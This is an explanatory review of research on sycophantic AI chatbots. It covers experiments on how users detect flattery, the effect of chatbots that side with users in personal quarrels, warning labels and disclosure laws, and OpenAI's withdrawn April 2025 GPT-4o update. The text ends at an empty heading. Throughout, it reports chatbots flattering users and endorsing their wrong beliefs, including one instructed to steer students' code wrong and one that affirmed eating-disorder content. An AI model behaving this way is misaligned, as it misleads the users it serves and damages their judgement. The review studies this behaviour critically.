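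In their comments, 26 of the roughly 56 participants whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A 26-year-old whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement but explained it differently: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". By Kunstman and colleagues' measure, he wasn't discounting the agreement at all, because he credited his own arguments for it.

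### Do several friendly signals add up to a motive?

Sun and Wang's explanation is that users infer an intention as friendly signals accumulate. A user takes a single signal, such as agreement, at face value. When praise comes with it, the combination starts to look like a strategy, and the user draws on what he knows about persuasion. In Jones's terms, the second signal makes the motive transparent.

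This predicts one suspicious chatbot and three that seem reasonably authentic. But the neutral, balanced chatbot, which gave no friendly signals, scored 3.71, only 0.16 above the one that did everything to please. This may be because one of the three statements is about whether the responses felt artificial, and a dry summary of pros and cons can feel artificial without seeming sycophantic.

The separate comparisons are also weaker than the overall pattern. Sun and Wang describe the praising chatbot as significantly more authentic when it stayed balanced, but their margins of error suggest that a gap as large as 0.48 would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time if agreement made no difference. Researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. For the gap of 0.38 between the neutral chatbots, the figure is about 19 per cent.

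It is unclear how strongly participants felt the difference in tone. On qualities such as being complimentary, warm and polite, they rated the praising chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. The test result reported with these averages would require a gap of about 0.4 rather than 0.16, so either the averages or the test result must contain an error. The comments suggest that people did notice the praise, and the neutral chatbots may have scored well because they were polite.

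Users were worse at noticing adaptation. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, users of the adapting chatbots gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 7. Users of the balanced ones gave 4.01, although those chatbots hadn't adjusted anything. The adapting chatbots had begun with a neutral overview, which made their change of position visible. People who state their opinion before asking a chatbot for advice never see its starting position, so they have less evidence of any change.

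People's reactions in a six-minute exchange about driverless cars may also differ from their reactions in longer relationships or on subjects they care about more. Users could become more suspicious as they see the same phrases repeated, or less suspicious as they get used to them.

### Whether the flattering chatbot lost trust

According to the paper's abstract, praise combined with agreement reduced trust, but Sun and Wang report no direct comparison of trust across the four chatbots. They report a mediation analysis, which here estimates how much of agreement's effect on trust passes through authenticity.

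The table gives their estimates of how much this indirect effect of agreement differed between the praising and neutral chatbots. A negative number means agreement raised trust less when the chatbot also praised. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. The last column is a check calculated from the printed standard errors.

| Kind of trust | Estimate | Standard error | Printed 95% interval | Interval implied by the standard error |
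| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the chatbot as reliable and expert | −0.16 | 0.09 | −0.37 to −0.01 | −0.34 to 0.02 |
| Feeling an emotional bond with it | −0.14 | 0.08 | −0.20 to −0.05 | −0.30 to 0.02 |
| Intending to use and recommend it | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.24 to −0.05 | −0.28 to 0.04 |

The method can produce lopsided intervals, so the interval in the first row is plausible, though it only just excludes zero. The printed intervals in the other two rows are much too narrow for their standard errors. If the standard errors are right, neither result is clearly different from zero.

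Agreement also raised trust by reducing psychological reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbots and 2.75 with the balanced ones, and this difference raised trust in the chatbot's reliability by an estimated 0.25. The praising chatbot lost less trust than that through lower authenticity. The 0.16 in the table corresponds to the whole reversal in authenticity (0.48 plus 0.38), and the praising chatbot accounts for about 0.09 of that 0.16. These figures come from separate analyses and can't strictly be added up, but they suggest that a chatbot that praises and agrees may gain more trust by agreeing than it loses by seeming insincere.

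Praise made participants feel more as if they were dealing with a person, and that feeling raised all three kinds of trust. The "yes man" chatbot could therefore have been the least authentic of the four without being the least trusted.

Participants' opinions of driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Sun and Wang also counted how many people who started with a clear opinion kept it or held it more strongly. With the chatbots that agreed with participants, the proportion was 72.9 per cent for the neutral one and 67.9 per cent for the praising one. With the balanced chatbots, it was 57.1 per cent for the neutral one and 60.4 per cent for the praising one. Sun and Wang see this as a sign that agreement without praise entrenches opinions most. But the difference between the two agreeing chatbots amounts to two or three people, and opinions changed slightly less on average with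 those two than with the balanced ones.

### Agreement with wrong answers

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) used questions with definite answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died, rather than matters of opinion, such as whether driverless cars are a good idea. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final one. Fifty used ordinary ChatGPT and fifty used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the chatbot for the first of three questions but not for the other two. After each question, half of each group learned the correct answer.

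With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 consulted the chatbot and followed it on all three questions. With the agreeable version, 29 did. Carro counts this as trust, but following a chatbot that always agrees means keeping one's own answer, so a participant who thought it worthless could have behaved the same way. Among the people who never saw the correct answers, 15 of the 16 who used the agreeable chatbot throughout said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason.

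Carro concludes that people distrust sycophancy even when they can't check the facts. The comments support this, but the trust questionnaire supports it less clearly. Among users of the agreeable chatbot, trust fell significantly only for those who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016). It did not change significantly for the rest (p = 0.26), although with 25 people in the group, the test could easily have missed a modest fall.

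Carro also points out that the agreement was highly exaggerated, so people may have reacted to its tone as much as to its content. The final sample excluded 70 other participants because they hadn't followed instructions or because their chatbot had slipped into giving accurate answers, so the flattery tested was unusually consistent.

The damage to the chatbot's reputation was limited too. In the group with the agreeable version, 38 per cent said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They didn't extend their distrust to chatbots in general. They blamed the customised version or its instructions, an explanation that isn't easily available when an employee is caught flattering his manager.

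### Agreement that users missed

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a subtler kind of sycophancy on a harder task. They gave 24 undergraduates two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each one with a chatbot's help. Each student used both of the study's chatbots, one per program.

Before each reply, a separate AI model identified what the student believed and whether the belief was mistaken. One chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs whether or not they were right. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistakes. Suppose a student asks how to fix underfitting (a model being too simple for its data) when their model is actually too complex. The sycophantic chatbot helps them make it even more complex.

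The researchers scored each repaired program from 0 per cent (the faulty original) to 100 per cent (all errors fixed). Students averaged 49 per cent with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one, a score statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant. Only the correcting chatbot moved students away from beliefs that had been wrong at the start.

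Only 7 of the 24 students could describe a difference between the chatbots that involved agreement. Another 5 noticed a difference but attributed it to features such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. A sample this small could miss a modest preference, but the ratings showed no gap comparable to the one in performance.

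The students were partly aware of the effects. They said the correcting chatbot had done more to make them consider alternatives, and they thought their program had improved more with it. But some didn't attribute the effects to the chatbot. One student believed he had done worse because he had asked irrelevant questions, and another thought he had got no alternative ideas because he hadn't asked open-ended questions. Because they blamed themselves, these students had little reason to discount what the chatbot told them.

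Sycophancy did less harm to the accuracy of students' beliefs if they used chatbots a lot, although these students were no better at noticing it. Neither finding is very secure, since only 9 of the 24 students used chatbots less than daily. In Johnson and Gardner's account, by contrast, experienced users were easier to flatter.

Two features of the experiment probably made the sycophancy more harmful than it would be in ordinary use. The model that looked for mistakes had the solutions, so the sycophantic chatbot had exact information about which beliefs to support. The researchers also encouraged students to write down their theories before asking about them. In trial runs, when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved similarly. Users who keep their guesses to themselves give the chatbot little to agree with, even if they can't detect flattery.

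### What gives a flattering machine away

Open praise is the easiest sign of ingratiation to notice because it is explicit. Several students in Bo and colleagues' experiment said that an upbeat, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots made them doubt the answers, and one said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". But both chatbots in the experiment were pleasant, so the students couldn't use tone to decide which one to doubt.

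Tone can also mislead a user in the other direction. In one example, the correcting chatbot calls the student's suggestion a great idea and then explains what is wrong with it. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people found the chatbot that praised them but kept giving both sides about as authentic as any other. A user who treats praise as the warning sign will therefore distrust some good advice and accept agreement that comes without compliments. If a company responded to complaints by removing only the compliments, its chatbot could become better at flattery while agreeing just as much as before.

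Facts that the user can check are a better test. Carro's participants could recognise a wrong month as soon as they saw the right one. Bo and colleagues' students could see their program's scores throughout, but didn't know enough to tell whether a bad score came from their own mistake or from the chatbot's advice. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot for someone who knows the field. People who ask for help usually don't know it, and some questions, such as who is in the right in a personal quarrel, have no answer to look up. Cheng (2025) found that when people described such a quarrel, sycophantic replies left them surer that they were in the right.

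For such questions, Plutarch's test of reversing your opinion to see whether a flatterer follows works better on a chatbot than on a person. An employee would notice if his manager reversed her opinion. A chatbot's user can give it opposite opinions in two separate conversations, with any memory feature turned off, and compare the replies. Both of Sun and Wang's adapting chatbots would fail this test because their instructions were to tell enthusiasts only the benefits and sceptics only the risks.

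## A chatbot that always takes the user's side, with and without a warning

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, it usually gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side. Some of the same researchers then repeated the chat with a warning on the screen to see whether suspicion would protect people.

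### Three experiments about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it affirms the user's actions or self-image, even when it contradicts what the user wrote. For example, "You did what's right for you" is a sycophantic reply to a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong.

To measure how often AI models side with the user, researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. In every case, readers had voted against the poster. Eleven leading AI models affirmed the poster's actions 51 per cent of the time on average.

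The first two experiments used four disputes of this kind. Participants imagined being the person in the wrong but did not know how the readers had voted. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot took their side and the other did not. The first affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they aimed for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

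Suppose Ruth leaves an old friend off the guest list for her birthday, and the friend is hurt. The chatbot that takes her side tells her it was reasonable to keep the party small. The disapproving one points out that the friend had good reason to expect an invitation.

Participants then rated, on 7-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were among people whose adviser took their side.

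| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people know their own quarrels much better than one they have just read about. Even so, the live chat left people feeling 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

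Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those with a disapproving adviser, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose adviser had taken their side. Such a letter is closer to a real apology to a friend than a rating is, though it still isn't one.

The effect may have occurred because replies that took the user's side were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Ruth would finish the conversation with new reasons for keeping the party small, but she wouldn't understand any better why her friend was upset.

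### What participants thought of the chatbot

When the chatbot took their side, participants rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more. They were also 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

People reacted much less positively to Sun and Wang's "yes man" chatbot, which praised its users as well as agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in their first experiment. Taking the user's side raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, though this result was barely statistically significant. The warmer tone had no detectable effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right.

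Trust may also depend on how strongly a chatbot validates its user. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people judge replies at five levels of validation. They found that trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first and then fell. Jones expected liking for a human flatterer to rise and fall in the same way. A chatbot that affirms users about as much as commercial products do may be near the level where trust and perceived competence peak.

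### The same reply from a person or a machine

The second experiment separated opinions of the adviser from the adviser's influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording did not depend on the label.

When the adviser was labelled human rather than AI, participants' trust in its integrity was 1.09 points higher and their trust in its competence 0.56 points higher, and they were more inclined to come back to it. But the label had no significant effect on how much they felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, whichever side the reply took.

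Judging by the margins of error in the paper, the experiment could have missed a difference of roughly half a point between the two labels, compared with an overall effect of 1.55 on feeling in the right. Distrust of AI is also different from suspicion of flattery. A participant might doubt that a machine understands friendship without wondering whether its answer was meant to please.

Perceived objectivity seems to have mattered more than the label. The reply that took the user's side made participants feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and this effect was stronger among those who rated the adviser as more objective. Jones's theory would predict this, because an objective adviser has no ulterior motive.

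But participants gave these ratings after reading the reply, and people tend to call an adviser objective once it has convinced them, so being persuaded may have led them to give high ratings. In the first experiment, people with a more positive attitude to AI in general were also more easily persuaded that they were in the right. This result is less open to the same objection, because a single reply is unlikely to have changed their general attitude much.

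### What the siding chatbot was compared with

No group in these experiments got a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. Their figures therefore show the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving replies, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is due to flattery.

Suppose Ruth would have rated herself 4 out of 7 without advice. If the chatbot that sided with her raised her rating to 4.5 and the disapproving one lowered it to 3.5, the gap between the two ratings would be 1 point. It would also be 1 point if the first chatbot left her at 4 and the disapproving one lowered her to 3. In the second case, the disapproving chatbot caused the whole gap, so a warning about flattery would have no inflated rating to correct.

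Some later evidence suggests that part of the gap comes from the chatbot challenging users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two studies. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version put accuracy before agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth was the ordinary model without special instructions. Across both studies, participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. In the policy discussions, users of the accuracy-first version were more likely than users of the ordinary model to lose confidence in their opinion. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds.

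The ordinary model was an imperfect baseline, however, because it also tended to agree with users. On a standard test, it agreed with their stated views 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 per cent for the most sycophantic one. Only about 50 people talked to each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

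*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with an impartial one to separate the effects of affirmation from those of challenge. As its title indicates, it is mainly about how people come to feel about dealing with other people over time. That bears more directly on whether Ruth will phone her friend at all than on whether she thinks she was right to leave her friend out.

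Sycophantic advice can push people away from their first inclination. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which drew on 10,022 conversations, counts a chatbot as sycophantic if it raises more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. The chatbot's advice still moved choices away from that leaning on average. This is plausible because a user who has already thought of most of the arguments for her own side can learn more from two new objections than from five familiar reasons.

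Each of the three experiments on quarrels also covered a single conversation and measured intentions shortly afterwards, rather than what people later did. Ruth might still apologise the following week, after talking to her sister.

### Four banners above the same chat

If people trust a siding chatbot because they don't realise what it is doing, a warning ought to help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict for eight turns. All of them talked to the same chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Only the banner above the conversation varied:

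- One group saw no banner.
- A second saw a basic notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A third saw a sycophancy warning, which said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The last group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed on the screen throughout, so nobody had to remember it.

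Ibrahim and colleagues report the results as standardised differences (d). A d of 0.15 means that two groups' averages differ by 15 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. This is a small difference, because the average person in the higher group would score above only about 56 per cent of the lower group.

The basic notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's intention to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18. Neither reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

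For scale, the first column of figures below gives the effect of the chatbot that took the user's side in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, roughly converted from their published results into the same units.

| Outcome | Siding instead of disapproving chatbot | Sycophancy warning | Warning that adds the harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
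| Intention to return | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

By this comparison, the warnings removed more than half of the extra trust in the chatbot's integrity and about a third of the extra trust in its competence. They removed only about a seventh of users' extra conviction that they were in the right, and that reduction could be due to chance.

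### How much the null result rules out

The paper's title is stronger than its data justify. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest benefit they would consider meaningful. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely below 0.15. The table gives these intervals, and positive numbers mean that the warning helped.

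| Banner | Benefit for feeling in the right | Benefit for willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic AI notice | −0.06 to 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Warning that adds the harms | −0.02 to 0.20 | −0.12 to 0.09 |

For feeling in the right, the ranges for both of the real warnings extend past 0.15, so the results are inconclusive under the researchers' rule. A benefit of 0.20 would undo nearly a third of the effect in the earlier live chat. For willingness to repair, the warning that adds the harms does meet the rule. But the whole effect of siding with the user was only about 0.26 on this measure, so even a warning that undid half of it would fall below the 0.15 threshold.

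The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it looks, because the warnings had nearly the same effect on both. Each warning changed trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11, which was significant, and feeling in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. The two outcomes differ in how much the flattery had changed them in the first place. Only the earlier experiment can show that difference, because every group in this one talked to a sycophantic chatbot.

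For the same reason, the experiment can't show how the warnings would affect people's response to good advice. If the same banner appeared above a balanced chatbot, Ruth might use it as an excuse to ignore the point about her friend.

The participants also weren't very suspicious. The chatbot's instructions were to take the user's side every time, but the banner said only that it "may" agree with people who are wrong. Ruth could believe the banner and still think she happened to be right. Someone who knew the instructions would have had good reason to ignore the chatbot's approval. Participants' trust had fallen by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, so one would expect only a mild effect on their judgement.

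Cheng and colleagues' comparison of human and AI advisers is stronger evidence on this point. Trust in the adviser's integrity differed by about half a standard deviation between the two, roughly three times the difference the warnings made, yet their advice had about the same influence. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a simple banner removes most of the influence of a chatbot that takes the user's side. They don't show whether someone thoroughly convinced that the chatbot was flattering her would resist it.

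### Why a warning might not be enough

The first of Ibrahim and colleagues' three explanations is that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while the flattery works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. They cite Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiment as a precedent. Their own data fit this explanation, because neither warning significantly reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. This doesn't prove that the feeling changed people's judgement of the quarrel, since the feeling would also have stayed the same if the warnings were too weak.

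Their second explanation is that people may accept the warning but think it applies to someone else. Psychologists call this tendency to see bias in others but doubt it in oneself the third-person effect. Because the banner appears in every conversation, Ruth can't tell from it whether the chatbot is flattering her about this party. A more specific message, such as a note that the chatbot has not yet mentioned her friend's point of view, might be harder to dismiss.

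The third possibility is that a warning backfires. Someone who reads it may feel she now understands how the chatbot works, and so rely on it more. This possibility has the least support here, since people who saw the stronger warnings felt, if anything, slightly less in the right.

A simpler explanation is that a listener can discount an opinion more easily than an argument. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that she did nothing wrong, and reminds her that her flat holds only twelve people and that her friend missed the last two parties. The warning gives her a reason to ignore the verdict, but the two facts are true no matter who points them out. She also still hasn't heard the other side of the story, which the warning doesn't include.

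If that is right, changing the replies should work better than labelling them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could include several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think a situation through before offering validation. For example, asking Ruth what the friend had been expecting might help her more than any banner.

### Warnings in political conversations

Sycophancy can affect political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, and its title states the main result. Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings in political discussions in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' description of that study, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause.

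A warning did work when chatbots were instructed to change people's political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

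The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. Telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. The banners had nearly the opposite effect, lowering opinions of the chatbot but hardly changing its influence, although trust in AI generally is not the same as trust in one chatbot.

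The two results can be reconciled in at least three ways. First, people may use a warning mainly to reject what they don't want to hear. Fogg and Nass's players did something similar when they dismissed random criticism but enjoyed random praise. Someone whose chatbot argues against her views on housing welcomes a reason to ignore it, but Ruth doesn't want to ignore a chatbot that says she behaved well.

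The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand named a motive in theirs, and in Jones's theory a motive is what makes people discount a human flatterer. The banners described what the chatbot might do, but not why anyone would build it that way.

Finally, the results may differ partly because of how the effect was measured. Orchinik and Rand's warning had a benefit of only about 2 points on the original 100-point scale, which they could detect because they asked for people's views both before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues compared different people after the chat, each with a different quarrel, and that variety could easily hide an effect of similar size. Testing the same warning on a chatbot that sides with the user and one that opposes them, with ratings before and after, would help separate these explanations.

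### AI labels and what the law requires

Most disclosure rules only require that people be told they are dealing with AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such a label on written arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

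Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. This null result is more precise than the one for the sycophancy warnings, since it rules out a loss of more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Participants did not overlook the label, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw it believed it. However, the message persuaded older people less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

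Labels do make people less likely to believe AI-generated images. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label reduced belief in the claim an image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event, so learning that an AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is. Advice about a quarrel is more like the argument, since much of it consists of reasons that Ruth can assess for herself.

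The European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, as Gallegos and colleagues note, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 called for similar rules. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. A New York bill, S9051B, would instead prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

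The notices required in Europe and California resemble the basic banner, which had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. This is unsurprising, because participants had signed up to talk to a chatbot and presumably knew what it was. The required notices identify the chatbot as an AI but don't warn that it tends to agree with users. They can still help people who don't know they are talking to an AI, and they serve other purposes, such as making AI-generated material easier to trace.

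Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to measure how often a model affirms its users, including users who are in the wrong, before releasing the model. This audit would not depend on Ruth noticing anything.

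## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025 and whether users leave a flatterer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users much more than before. The company began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, which makes the episode a very large-scale example of a chatbot flattering too openly. It doesn't show whether users would have left if OpenAI had kept the update, but several later experiments bear on that question.

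### How the flattery got into the model

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's flattery on focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

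According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

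OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why ridicule caught what ratings missed

By then the flattery had become a news story. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's first explanation, Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about it. On OpenAI's forum, a user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model was manipulating people by calling them brilliant, visionary and even divine.

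Some users deliberately tested ChatGPT for flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. Unlike many people who really want advice, this user knew what a responsible answer would look like.

The people who rated answers one at a time were the targets of the flattery, while those who laughed at screenshots were bystanders, who tend to judge flatterers more harshly. In April 2025 thousands of people could look at each other's conversations, so anyone pleased to be told that his idea was brilliant could see how many other users had received the same praise.

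The number of users probably mattered too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the update made 95 of every 100 conversations slightly more pleasant and the other 5 absurd. The average rating would rise, so a small test would look like a success. But if 500 million people each had one conversation in the first week, 25 million would see something absurd, and only a few would need to post it for the problem to become public.

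OpenAI doesn't separate public ridicule from the other things it monitored that weekend, including early usage and user feedback. Some of that feedback may have come through the same buttons users had pressed to reward the flattery. OpenAI also reports no fall in the number of users, though a few days would have been too short for many people to leave. The episode is therefore good evidence that flattered users can complain effectively, but hardly any evidence that they will leave.

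### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and this time many users complained that they had lost a warmer and more supportive companion. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over the objections of some users.

These users wanted GPT-4o as they had known it for months, not the April update, which had lasted less than a week. They may also have been different people from those who complained in April, and people can miss a chatbot's warmth without missing its tendency to agree with them. Still, public pressure brought back an agreeable model about as quickly as it had removed the extremely agreeable April version. OpenAI later resisted such pressure when it retired the model in 2026.

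### How users notice flattery and what they do about it

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people talked about ChatGPT's flattery between July and December 2025. They searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from some 54,000 users.

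Users recognized the flattery most easily from stock phrases, such as an opening that called the question fantastic. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be someone else, or putting the same question to a rival chatbot. Several noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded a question, which is Plutarch's test of a flatterer. Their memories were less reliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in its April release and became sycophantic only after May. This is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's account, though he may have been thinking of the version that OpenAI restored.

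Many users also believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and paying. OpenAI describes the April flattery as a mistake, but by Jones's reasoning, believing there was a motive is enough to make these users suspicious.

Users who noticed the flattery had several ways to handle it:

- Some wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge them.
- Some hid their own opinion and asked for the benefits and drawbacks of a choice.
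- Some skipped the compliments and read only the rest.
- Some moved to another chatbot.
- Some stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

Skipping the compliments is the weakest of these defences, because the whole answer can be slanted in the user's favour. Bo and colleagues' trial runs suggested that hiding one's opinion works better. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with weak business ideas and found that it approved of them all. He also set it to challenge his reasoning and reported switching to Grok, a rival chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

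Noshin and colleagues estimated how common some of these reactions were by searching for words typical of them. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned instructions to reduce sycophancy, and 1.3 per cent concerned lost trust. Roughly 9.5 per cent expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 10 per cent expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. Word searches can't reliably distinguish praise for the flattery from praise for something else about ChatGPT, so the last two figures show only that neither reaction was rare. People who had left ChatGPT for good were also less likely to post in a forum about it, and people who never noticed the flattery had no reason to complain.

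Those who welcomed it were often lonely, recovering from trauma or short of confidence. Some credited ChatGPT with helping them recognise that someone was abusing them, and a few with saving their lives. One, who worked in mental health, argued that GPT-4o didn't only praise people but also acknowledged how hard it had been for them to ask for help. Such encouragement isn't sycophantic if the facts support it, but it is if the chatbot would say the same to someone making a serious mistake.

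The economist Raphaël Raux and colleagues at MIT are testing whether some people benefit from flattery. In LaMontagne's article about the project, *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish between moving an answer closer to what the user believes and using a reassuring tone, which can accompany a correct answer. A nervous new employee might do better with a reassuring tone, as long as the answer stayed the same.

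Flattery also harmed users who recognised it late. One user had been convinced that his project would succeed, then realised that ChatGPT had been flattering him and lost all motivation to continue. He eventually discounted the praise, but he had already planned around it, and he no longer knew which of his remaining beliefs about the project to keep.

### Choosing between an agreeable chatbot and a critical one

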